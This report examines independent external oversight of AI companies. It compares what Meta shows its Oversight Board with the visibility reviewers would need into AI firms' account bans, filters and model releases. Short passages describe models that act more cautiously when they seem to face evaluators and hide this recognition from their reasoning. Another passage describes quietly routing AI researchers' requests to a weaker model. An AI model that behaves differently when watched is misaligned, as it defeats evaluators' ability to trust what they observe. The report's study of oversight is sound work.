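# Independent external oversight of AI companies: what reviewers need to see of internal decisions

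## What external oversight of an AI company is and what it reviews

External oversight of an AI company means that people outside the company examine its decisions. These companies build large AI models, such as the ones behind the chatbots Claude (from Anthropic) and ChatGPT (from OpenAI). Their decisions range from closing one customer's account to releasing a new model to millions of people. An external reviewer may be an oversight board, an evaluator, an auditor or a regulator. All of them depend on evidence that is mostly on the company's servers and in its staff's memories, so their reviews are limited by what the company is willing or required to share. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has proposed that AI companies should show outside reviewers at least as much as Meta shows that board.

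In April 2026, Anthropic closed more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, and the staff lost their integrations and conversation histories. Anthropic wrote in its notice to Belo, which NDTV quoted in *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations and that its team had then reviewed those signals. It did not name a specific rule. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, wrote that the closure had apparently been a false positive. His complaint had spread widely online by then, and Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic found the mistake by itself or gave in to the bad publicity.

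An outside reviewer who has only the closure and the notice cannot tell which of several explanations is right. The detection software may have misread ordinary financial work as fraud, and a hurried employee may have agreed with it. The software may have been right about one person's conversation, and a rule may then have closed the whole organisation's accounts for one member's conduct. Or nobody may have reviewed the case, and the sentence about the team may appear in every notice. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the suspension to automated safeguards alone, although Anthropic had claimed a human check. Each explanation calls for a different repair: retraining the filter, giving staff more time per case, or rewriting the rule.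 Without knowing which one applies, the reviewer can order Anthropic to reopen the accounts, which it did without such an order, but cannot make a useful recommendation about future closures.

### Four kinds of reviewer

People who call for outside oversight of AI have quite different bodies in mind, and these bodies answer different questions.

A case board reviews individual decisions and judges whether each was right. Meta's Oversight Board is the main working example. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on it, told Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that he thinks of the work as a bit like judicial review, with Meta's published content rules in place of statutes. The board also checks Meta's decisions against international human rights law. A board of this type would review Belo's complaint by asking whether Anthropic's usage policy, fairly read, justified the closure.

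An evaluator tests a model or other software to find out what it does and under which conditions. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this testing found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. An evaluator could also run Anthropic's detection software over a few thousand accounts known to be innocent and count the alarms. This would measure the software's false alarm rate, but it would not show who closed Belo's accounts.

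An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verifying that specific claims are true and evaluating the company's systems and practices against the relevant standards. For example, Anthropic claims that its team reviewed the signals. An auditor can verify this by sampling closures and checking each for evidence that a person read it.

In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI company. Even a written standard may not be enough. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes it as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Some proposals would have the state license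 private verification bodies, which would then compete to certify developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting a developer choose its own safety auditor creates a conflict of interest.

A regulator checks whether the company broke the law and can penalize it if it did. Laws can also create evidence by requiring companies to report on what they do. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, requires Anthropic to publish reports on its content moderation and complaint handling in Europe for certain features of Claude.

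Oversight bodies can fit more than one of these categories. The British and American institutes belong to governments but work as evaluators, and an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for a time, might both test models and check the company's claims. It still helps to decide which question a review must answer before setting it up, because the evidence needed to answer one question is often useless for another.

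### Three kinds of decision

The decisions under review differ at least as much as the reviewers do.

Decisions about users, the most familiar kind, include bans, blocked requests and reports to the police or other authorities. Anthropic's help page lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, an account created from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both detection systems and reports from users, so a decision may begin with either. A closure like Belo's should leave a decision record, the stored facts of what triggered the decision, who or what made it, under which rule, when, and what followed, which is normally the only part the user sees.

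Sometimes users are not told that a decision has been made about their request. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Fable 5 would default to a less capable model when, for example, an AI researcher was using it to build another AI. After researchers complained, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible. Before the change, a researcher whose request went to the weaker model received no notice that they could appeal, and any record of the decision was in the company's logs.

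Reports to authorities are similar. Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the second half of 2025, using detection models and software that compares uploads with known images. Other kinds of cases involve more discretion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers spying, fraud and hacking by users, and describes the company as sharing intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Somebody had to judge what was appropriate each time, so a reviewer would want to see the criterion as well as the list of referrals.

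Decisions about models, meaning how the company trains, tests, uses and releases them, often have no identifiable victim. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The evidence would be the history of the filter's settings, any approval for leaving that traffic out, and the messages in which staff first noticed the gap. A board that waits for complaints would probably never hear of such a case, because nobody lost an account or had a reason to appeal.

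A model also makes some decisions itself, while answering a question or acting as an agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools, such as editing files or sending email). These outputs result from the model's training and the text it is given. No employee chooses them, and often no written rule determines them. Krywko describes an experiment at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, whose researchers gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the person asking. The differences were small on average, but answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning.

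Such a decision leaves behind a transcript, a log of any actions taken, and sometimes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model is also evidence, since a reviewer can run the same version again on the same input. The chain of thought is unreliable evidence. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person they were talking to, and that this is no longer visible in newer models. A model that can identify an evaluator may therefore behave more carefully than it does with customers, without any sign of this in the transcript.

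The three kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. When a chatbot declines a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the user could see much the same message either way.

### How a company makes a model, and what each stage leaves behind

A large language model begins as a set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In the first phase of training, software gives the model enormous amounts of text and has it predict each next fragment, adjusting the weights slightly after every prediction. Over trillions of fragments, the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The second phase shapes how the model behaves. People, including the contractors on the feedback platforms, or other models grade its answers, and further training makes well-graded answers more likely. During training, the company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints.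 To find out where a bad habit came from, a reviewer can compare the checkpoints from before and after it appeared, if the company kept them, and read the instructions given to the graders.

Testing overlaps with training. The company runs its own evaluations, and its staff or hired experts try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model (red-teaming). Only some of the resulting scores and transcripts become public. Brundage and colleagues complain that the published material rarely has enough detail for an outsider to judge the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

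Employees often use a model before any customer does, and some models are never released. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal system named Model 2, which it has no plans to release. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, and a company may keep its most dangerous systems for itself. The evidence consists of access lists, usage logs and internal incident reports, none of which are visible to an outsider who can test only public products.

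Someone at the company approves each model's release, perhaps over a colleague's objection, and the record should name the people involved. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. A reviewer would look for signs of that pressure in the approval records and in drafts from before the approval. The company then adds filters, standing instructions and monitoring around the model, and keeps changing all of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding that was accurate when it was made can mislead within days or weeks. Anyone who investigates the Belo closure months later needs the filter as it ran in April, because the current version may behave quite differently.

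### Visibility, publication and power

From here on, visibility means what a reviewer can learn from records, systems, models and staff about how a decision was made. Staff belong in this definition. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily".

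A company can publish a lot of information to everyone and still give reviewers very little visibility into its decisions. By its own published count, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Reversals rose from about 3% of appeals to nearly 11%. The filters may have got worse, or the people reading appeals may have become more generous or had more time. An outsider cannot tell from these totals which explanation is right, why any one account was closed, or even whether Belo is among the 42,000.

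Sometimes a reviewer instead sees a great deal and the public sees only the conclusion. Financial auditors work this way, and Brundage and colleagues take them as a model, arguing that many safety details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) put more weight on publication, but they mainly want the reviewer's decisions and reasons published, so that others can criticise them and later cases can build on them. The two positions are compatible, because a reviewer can keep the company's files private and still publish its own reasoning.

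The power to change a decision is another separate matter. Meta's Oversight Board has some of this power, since its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its broader recommendations are not binding. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an essay by one of the board's founding members, acknowledges this limit. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

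A body with the same power over Anthropic could have reopened Belo's accounts without learning anything about why they were closed. An evaluator might know exactly why a model is unsafe but have no way to delay its release. Visibility into a company's decisions probably matters most where the reviewer cannot compel the company to act. A board can impose its view on a single case, but it has to persuade the company to change a filter or a rule, and it will struggle to do that if it cannot show what went wrong.

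## What Meta shows its Oversight Board and why AI companies are asked to match it

Nossel made her proposal in a 2026 Guardian article. She wrote that the Oversight Board depends on Meta to tell it whether people or automation made a decision, and what went wrong when the company removed content it should have left up. She argued that AI companies must disclose at least as much. She returned to AI oversight in September with *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), and on 1 October the Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers.

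This equal-visibility proposal uses Meta's practice as its standard, so it is only as demanding as that practice. The board has published a fair amount about what it asks Meta and what it receives in response.

### The board's powers and who pays for it

A case normally starts with a user who has run out of appeals inside Meta. The Oversight Board received 558,235 cases in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, and issued 65 decisions. Of these, 31 were summary decisions, a short form used when Meta has already reversed itself. A committee of members picks the cases, and a panel with at least one member from the region concerned decides each one. Meta has seven days to carry out the ruling on the post and 60 days to respond publicly to any recommendations.

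Meta can also ask the board to examine a whole practice and issue a policy advisory opinion. The board could not review account closures, the kind of decision Belo complained about, until this year, when it began a pilot on them.

Meta pays for all of the board's work. It put $130 million into a trust in 2019 and committed another $150 million in July 2022, when the board had about 80 staff, according to the Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report*. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back because it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to give more. Reuters (2026) reported in May that Meta had added an undisclosed sum to keep the board running through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites unnamed sources who say that Meta cut the funding significantly this year, has signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and has told members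 that it may stop paying altogether after that.

The Oversight Board's right to information is weaker than its charter suggests. The charter, the board's founding document, lets it request information it reasonably needs for its deliberations, but the board can't force Meta to answer. Its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, acknowledges that the board relies on Meta's cooperation, both for answers during a case and for evidence of what its recommendations later changed. The board also depends on Meta to renew its commitment to respond to questions about the cases Meta refers. When the new funding arrived, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced such a renewal as part of the good news in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

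### How many questions Meta answers

Once a panel has a case, it sends Meta written questions. In the last quarter of 2022, panels sent between 11 and 29 per case. The panel includes details from the questions and answers in its published decision, so researchers and users learn some of what the board learned.

The Oversight Board first counted the answers in October 2021, when Meta was still called Facebook. The table shows that count alongside later figures from the Board's *Q4 2022 transparency report* and figures for the case about the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol.

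| Decisions covered | Questions | Answered | Partly answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions published up to June 2021 | 156 | 130 (83%) | 12 (8%) | 14 (9%) |
| Trump suspension alone (May 2021) | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 (4%) | 7 (15%) |
| Five case decisions, late 2022 | 101 | 90 (89%) | 6 (6%) | 5 (5%) |
| Advisory opinion on cross-check, late 2022 | 74 | 58 (78%) | 11 (15%) | 5 (7%) |

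Meta answers most of the board's questions, which is more than almost any other outside body can say of a large technology company. The Trump decision falls within the period of the October 2021 count, so that case appears to account for half of the 14 refusals. Facebook would not tell the board how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, or whether it had studied the part its own design choices played in the events of 6 January. It argued that the board did not reasonably need some of the information, that the company could not technically provide some of it, and that legal privilege, privacy or safety prevented other answers. Facebook was more forthcoming about how staff had applied the rules to Trump's posts than about how its product worked.

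Other refusals in that period were more routine. In several cases, Facebook declined to describe a user's previous behaviour on the platform because it considered this irrelevant to the post under review. A reviewer of account bans would need that information, since bans are often based entirely on previous behaviour.

The late 2022 figures look better, but some of the five questions Meta left unanswered in the case decisions were important. In one case, Meta had removed a drill music video from Instagram after a request from London's Metropolitan Police. The board asked Meta for a copy of the request, and Meta declined. The board also sought information from the police under freedom of information law, and waiting for a reply delayed the decision. Freedom of information law can help only when a public authority holds a copy of the evidence, and an AI company's reasons for closing an account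 will usually be only in its own files.

In a case about a video of an attack on a Nigerian church, the board asked Meta what share of user reports from Sub-Saharan Africa it closes without any review. Meta was unable to answer. The board lists this with the refusals, but it is a different problem. A company cannot give reviewers a number it never recorded, even if they have a right to ask for it and the company is willing to answer. An AI company will have the same problem if it has not logged whether a person read a case.

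The counts also leave out anything nobody thought to ask about. When Facebook sent the Trump case to the board, it did not mention cross-check, its separate review system for prominent users, until it was answering a question. It later promised to volunteer the wider context of a case. By late 2022 the board was reporting that Meta gave it more technical detail, including how cases reach senior reviewers and how the company detects veiled threats. The 2024 annual report has no tally of questions, so readers cannot tell from it whether the improvement has lasted.

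When the Oversight Board shortlists a case, Meta checks its decision again and often finds that it was wrong. The board reported that Meta reversed itself in 14 of the 20 cases shortlisted in the first quarter of 2022, compared with 51 of 130 in the period before. The board looks for hard cases, so these are not general error rates. But the second look takes Meta very little effort and corrected many of its mistakes, and a reviewer at an AI company could probably get a similar result just by selecting cases.

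### Checking that Meta did what it promised

The board also asks for proof that Meta has carried out its recommendations. The board's data team tracks them separately from Meta's reports, using its own method, and the board described the data it received in 2024 as the most detailed so far. For example, Meta supplied figures on how quickly it deals with warnings from its Trusted Partners, a network of outside organisations that flag dangerous content. Meta resolved 69% of these warnings within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, while the volume grew fourfold. After the board criticised delays in cross-check, Meta reported that resolution time had fallen by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the queue.

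Some of the evidence depends less on Meta's word. The board had asked Meta to stop removing posts just for applying the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The board's own team then searched the Meta Content Library, a database of posts that Meta opens to researchers, and found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views. Meta built the database, but the board chose the search and counted the results. AI companies have no obvious equivalent, since conversations with a chatbot are private. A reviewer would need a protected sample of conversations, or the ability to run its own test prompts before and after a change.

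This tracking also helps explain the board's claim that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of its recommendations. The 2024 annual report gives a similar figure, 74%, but includes recommendations still in progress and those Meta described as work it was already doing. Published information showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of the 317 recommendations made by then, up from 24 in late 2022, and partially implemented 47, up from 11. Together, these made up about a third of the total. For another 47, Meta reported that it had acted or was already doing what the board wanted, but published nothing to demonstrate it. Meta also publishes its own account, and *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) covers 326 recommendations. Anyone who copies this arrangement should copy the categories too, because a single percentage would not have distinguished the changes Meta had made from those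 it had only promised.

Meta has withheld some data that the board badly wanted. After Meta wrongly removed several American posts about abortion, the board recommended that it regularly publish the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement. Because Meta has not done this, the board cannot tell whether those errors were isolated or part of a pattern. Meta also has not fully explained how confident its classifiers, the programs that predict whether a post breaks a rule, must be before they can remove a post without human review. In a review after five years, the board says it has "begun to get visibility" into some of Meta's automated and AI systems, but admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

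### What "at least as much" would mean

One could read the proposal as asking AI companies to copy Meta's charter, or to answer the same share of questions. Neither reading gets very far. The charter's wording leaves too much to the company, and a company can reach 89% by answering the easy questions. It makes more sense to look at the kinds of information that reach the board when the arrangement works, and to ask for the same kinds. For a closed account at an AI company, that would come to roughly the following:

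- the conversations, files or other activity that led to the closure, along with the rule and any internal guidance on applying it;
- whether software or a person made the decision, or each did part of it;
- if the company concedes an error, an explanation of how it happened;
- written answers to the reviewer's further questions, with a reason for each refusal and freedom for the reviewer to publish the refusal;
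- evidence, some months later, that the company has made the changes it agreed to.

Meta already gives part of this to ordinary users. After a recommendation from the board, it began telling users whether human or automated review led to the removal of their content. Explanations of errors are harder to get. In one early case, Facebook first claimed that a user had broken its rule on dangerous individuals, then discovered that it had lost an exception to the rule for three years. The exception clearly allowed the post. Nobody could have discovered this by studying only the post and the published rules.

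The first item on the list is the material that the decision was about, and experience in Europe suggests that it may be the hardest to get. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body set up with money from the Oversight Board's trust, settles disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. It reported in May 2026 that platforms seldom supply the content behind account suspensions. When a post is removed, the user can often describe it or send a copy. But a suspended user may not know which of several hundred posts led to the suspension, so the dispute body has no content to check against the rule. It can find for the user by default, but this restores the account without examining the reason for the suspension.

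An AI company's bans are much more like these suspensions than like the post removals on which the board built its practice. Even if Belo had cooperated fully, a reviewer would not have known which conversations in its 60-odd accounts to read.

### Testing the argument

The proposal rests on three claims: reviewers must be able to see what they are judging, Meta's practice shows that a certain minimum of visibility is feasible, and AI companies' decisions matter at least as much as Meta's. If all three are true, it is hard to justify letting AI companies show reviewers less than Meta does.

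The claim that reviewers need to see inside a company is too broad. Meta refused to hand over the police's request, but the board could still overturn Meta's decision on the drill video because it had the video and the rule. Comparing them does not require knowing who removed the video or why. An evaluator can likewise learn a good deal about a model by sending it questions from outside. But neither can judge the procedure that led to a decision without inside information, and that procedure is what a recommendation has to repair, as in the Belo case. If the claim is limited to judging procedure, it seems obviously right.

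A reviewer also learns less from the published rules of AI companies. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, compared Meta's roughly 80 pages of standards for social media with its chatbot use policy, which ran to just over three. OpenAI's guidelines came to little more than 1,000 words. When the published rules are that short, most of the actual rules must be in staff instructions, filter settings and the training of the model. A reviewer who sees only the published text therefore sees a smaller part of the actual rules than Meta's board does.

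Meta's record suggests that AI companies could explain some of their decisions to an outside board, but not necessarily all of them. The five cases of late 2022 produced 101 questions, a modest amount of work for Meta or a large AI developer, and none of the answers seems to have noticeably harmed Meta. But Meta mostly explains how its staff and software applied rules that people wrote, which somebody at the company can look up. A team that handles bans at Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same. If a board asks why a model gave one user dangerous advice, there may be no rule to look up and no employee who knows, and Meta's record offers little evidence that a company could give a good answer.

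The record also covers only one company. The board initially hoped other platforms would accept similar oversight, but by its own account none has. Its co-chairs have since argued publicly that they should (*Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, makes the case to the whole industry). Meta's example shows that a company can accept independent oversight and survive, but it gives no reason to think that others will volunteer.

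Yoshino and Lemos argue that if Meta's decisions about posts warranted independent oversight, AI companies' "architectural decisions" demand at least as much, because the risks include attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and autonomous systems that escape democratic control. This is convincing for the release of a powerful model but less so for an ordinary ban. Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours, whereas the board has dealt with the silencing of protesters in Iran. Still, the argument can hold even if some AI decisions matter less than some of Meta's, as long as enough of them are serious. A business that has built its work around a model, for example, can lose a great deal when the model suddenly becomes unavailable.

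The high stakes are a reason to give reviewers more visibility than Meta gives its board, not the equal visibility Nossel calls for, at least for decisions about releasing a model that could contribute to a biological attack. Meta's board reviews social media posts, so its level of access is an odd standard for those decisions.

### Is Meta's level the right one?

Critics can use the board's own complaints to argue that Meta's level is too low. The board lacks accuracy data for an important rule, and its view of Meta's automated systems is recent and partial. Nossel's wording anticipates some of this, since "at least" makes Meta's level a minimum. But a minimum often becomes the most that anyone provides, and an AI company could accept the proposal, give answers of Meta's quality and decline everything further as excessive. The best protection is to write down the kinds of information required,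 as in the list above, and to treat the gaps in what Meta provides as shortcomings. Otherwise an AI company could cite Meta's silence about its classifiers to justify its own.

The comparison will also change as Meta moves its moderation towards more advanced AI models. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* asks for more data gathering, openness about the findings and independent oversight during the change. If Meta agrees, the board will need to examine models much as a reviewer of an AI company would, and the standard AI companies are asked to match will rise. If Meta refuses, the board may see less of how decisions are made than it did when people made more of them.

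A deeper worry is that the board sees only what Meta agrees to show it. Early in 2025 Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies without consulting the board. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups then called on the board's members to resign in protest, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board could still ask about individual posts, but it had no say in the rules by which Meta would judge them. The board has also tried to work with AI companies, but Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta has not moved the process forward. Meta therefore has some influence over whether the board can review other companies.

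Yoshino and Lemos answer part of this. They think legislation is necessary but too slow to be enough on its own, and they want voluntary bodies that a company cannot easily undo. Their minimum requirements include irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms for members, a rule that the company can remove members only for cause, and a requirement that the company respond publicly to both rulings and recommendations. They find that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its mission, falls short of this standard because its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it under powers that few people understand.

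These safeguards protect the reviewer's independence, and all of them would carry over to an AI company without much change. But they don't include a right to information, so members with secure terms and a secure budget could still be given nothing to review. Nossel's proposal adds that right, and the two are better combined. A company that consented to both would find it hard to back out, since the reviewer would have the money to carry on for a while and the freedom to publish every unanswered question. This is a real deterrent, but publicity did not stop Meta from withholding its accuracy data, and it would probably have less effect on a company whose customers are mainly other businesses.

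The last objection is that Meta designed the board to review individual posts, usually after somebody has complained. Many of an AI company's most important decisions concern a whole model, and any complaint comes after millions of people have used it. Lawfare raised a similar point with Yoshino, asking whether an institution that picks a few cases to set precedents can provide meaningful oversight at the scale of AI. Carozza and Nossel add that social media disputes are mostly about what users may post, while disputes over chatbots are about what the company's own product tells users.

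Yoshino and Lemos concede that content moderation differs from AI governance, but argue that the same structural principles apply to both because each involves restraining a private company with great power over the public. This seems right for the structure of the oversight body, but the same evidence may not be enough. A ban leaves a decision record that a reviewer can request, whereas the decision to train a model in a certain way is spread across months of experiments, meetings and settings. The reviewer has to know a good deal about the company before knowing what to ask.

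The Oversight Board's advisory opinions are a better precedent for AI companies than its cases, because a reviewer of AI companies would mostly be asking about systems. For its opinion on cross-check, the board asked Meta 74 questions about that one system, and it described the result as significant disclosure despite some difficulty in getting it. Meta fully answered 78% of the questions, against 89% in the five cases. This fits the pattern of its refusals in the Trump case, with Meta more forthcoming about individual decisions than about the systems behind them. A Just Security essay by a founding member of the board suggests that boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users could each act as a check. A board that hears cases could review bans and wrongful refusals, while technical evaluators examined the models.

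Even that division of labour works only if somebody knows what to ask. A board with Meta's arrangement would have had no reason to ask about the biological-weapons filters that were off for contractors' conversations with Claude. Meta's closest practice to a remedy is its 2021 promise to volunteer the wider context of a case, which applies only once there is a case. For decisions about models, an AI company would have to report certain events without being asked, such as a safety filter found switched off or a release approved over an objection from its own staff.

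## Finding out whether a person or an automated system decided

Closing an account takes several steps, and software may carry out some of them while people carry out others. Anthropic's notice to Belo mentioned both, and a reviewer who asks only whether a person or a machine decided will probably get the same answer, which is hard to use. It works better to split the decision into four steps and ask about each:

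- detection, when something draws the company's attention to an account or a post, such as a classifier's flag, a user's report or a letter from the police;
- judgement, when a person or a program concludes that the account or post breaks a particular rule;
- action, when somebody or something chooses the penalty and applies it;
- appeal, when the company looks at the case again after a complaint.

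For each step, the reviewer records whether software, a person or both acted, and the evidence for this. The reviewer can enter "unknown" to mark what to ask about next. In Belo's case, according to the notice, software handled detection, and software and staff together handled judgement, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the staff's part. Outsiders do not know whether an employee or an automatic rule closed all the accounts, or who restored them and why.

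These answers determine what to call the decision. A decision is automated if it took effect without a person judging the individual case. It still counts as automated if a user's report started the process or an employee reviewed the decision on appeal. A decision is mixed if software and a person each did part of the work, typically because a classifier flagged something and an employee then confirmed the violation.

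### Why the answer matters

Facebook told the Oversight Board in one case that it was irrelevant whether a person or an automated system had removed a post. In October 2020, a user in Brazil had posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed nudity for this purpose. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software had failed to detect the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared on the image in Portuguese.

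Facebook restored the post after the board took the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. It also argued that the board should consider only the outcome, not whether software or a moderator had removed the post. The outcome might be enough for a ruling on one picture, but the board's recommendations depend on how the post was removed.

Whether a person or an automated system made the decision affects who should answer for an error. If a moderator misreads a post, the company should look at that person's training and workload. If a classifier acts alone, the people to question are those who allowed it to remove posts without a check. The company is responsible either way, but with automation, the important human decision is made earlier and by a different team.

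The remedy also depends on whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The board recommended that Facebook improve its detection of text in images, tell users when automation had acted against them, let them appeal to a human, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals. Most of these measures would have been pointless if a human moderator had made the mistake.

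Knowing whether a person or an automated system decided also gives reviewers some idea of how many other people the error affected. A classifier tends to treat similar images alike, and October is the month of the breast cancer campaign, so the classifier probably removed other posts like this one. Facebook learned of the error only because the board picked the case. It restored the post in early December, after the campaign had ended.

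Even here, one of the four steps remains unknown. The user had appealed to Facebook, which had said publicly that not all appeals would get human review. The board could only express concern that the removal had happened "potentially without human review or appeal".

### When software repeats a person's mistake

A human error can spread just as widely if software copies it. In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment with a cartoon imitating the national police crest, which showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, when it had three views.

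The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the cartoon's removal to a Media Matching Service bank, a database of images that Meta's reviewers have already judged. A human reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations. Software turns each image in a bank into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for posts that match it. Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning or leave them alone, and can use it to scan old posts as well as new ones.

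It helps to treat this as two decisions. A person decided to add the image to the bank. Software then made an automated decision about every copy, since nobody looked at this user's comment before it was removed. A record of the removal alone would show a match and no obvious fault, so it needs to link to the record of the bank entry, where the mistake happened.

Meta told the board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank. Either two people made the same mistake or the check did not work as Meta described. A record identifying both reviewers would show which happened.

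Of the 215 users who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won. Each time, a reviewer concluded that the cartoon was allowed, but nobody took it out of the bank, so the software could go on deleting copies. The successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later Meta had still not acted on it. The user whose case reached the board had lost on appeal because Meta applied a different rule, on violence and incitement, which it later admitted was also a mistake. Meta reports in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that its teams have since been building ways to flag such entries for another review, and testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

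The likely number of similar errors depends partly on who made the judgement and partly on whether software reuses it. When a moderator's mistake about an image is stored in a matching bank, it affects everyone who posts that image rather than just one user. Reviewers should therefore ask how many other decisions relied on the same judgement. Meta gave the board this number for the cartoon after a long check of the data, but barred the board from publishing it.

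Outsiders could not have worked any of this out. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) told the board that Meta published little about the bank, and that it was unclear whether the bank included hashes from a database that several companies share to find terrorist content. If it did, the person who misjudged the cartoon might have worked for another company.

Sometimes a decision involves no judgement at all. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported a sexualised AI-generated image of an Indian public figure to Meta as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. After the board selected the case, Meta removed the image for bullying and harassment. The image had stayed up because a time limit expired, and a company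 that counts only removals as decisions would have no record of this.

### Two ways to lose an account

*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published in June 2026, is the Oversight Board's first decision on a disabled account and the closest precedent for bans at AI companies. It describes two ways Meta disables accounts. Violations can add strikes to an account, and Meta's automated strike system disables it when the strikes reach a threshold. Meta can also disable an account for a single, serious enough violation after assessing the case individually.

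The Instagram account in this case had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who escalated the matter twice. The second time, internal experts identified the threats and Meta permanently disabled the account. The board agreed with this outcome but was concerned that Meta had acted only because the journalist had contacts inside the company.

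The account was also close to the strike threshold. If it had received a few more strikes earlier, Meta's software would have disabled it automatically, and perhaps nobody would have looked at the threats. The user would have lost the account either way, but the closure would have been based on a strike count instead of an expert's assessment of danger. To review a closure based on a count, a reviewer also needs the records of the individual strikes, since each strike is an earlier decision that may have been wrong.

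The board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case. Many came from people who had lost accounts and believed that no human had been involved, and some reported that Meta had denied their appeals within moments. The board acknowledges that these reports are anecdotal. SMEX, a nonprofit that works on digital rights in West Asia and North Africa, complained that even the board, when it announced the case, did not disclose whether moderators, software, a user's report or a government request had led to the first review.

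Because the case was a pilot, the board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. Under these principles, companies should tell users what role automation played in reviewing their conduct and in imposing the penalty, and whether a government asked for the review or the penalty. The board also considers an appeal ineffective if the company reruns the same automated process with the same inputs. It would prioritize human review in borderline cases, while SMEX wants every user to have at least one meaningful human review.

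The table applies the four steps to these cases and to Belo.

| Case | Detection | Judgement | Action | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer post | Software | Software | Software | Unknown |
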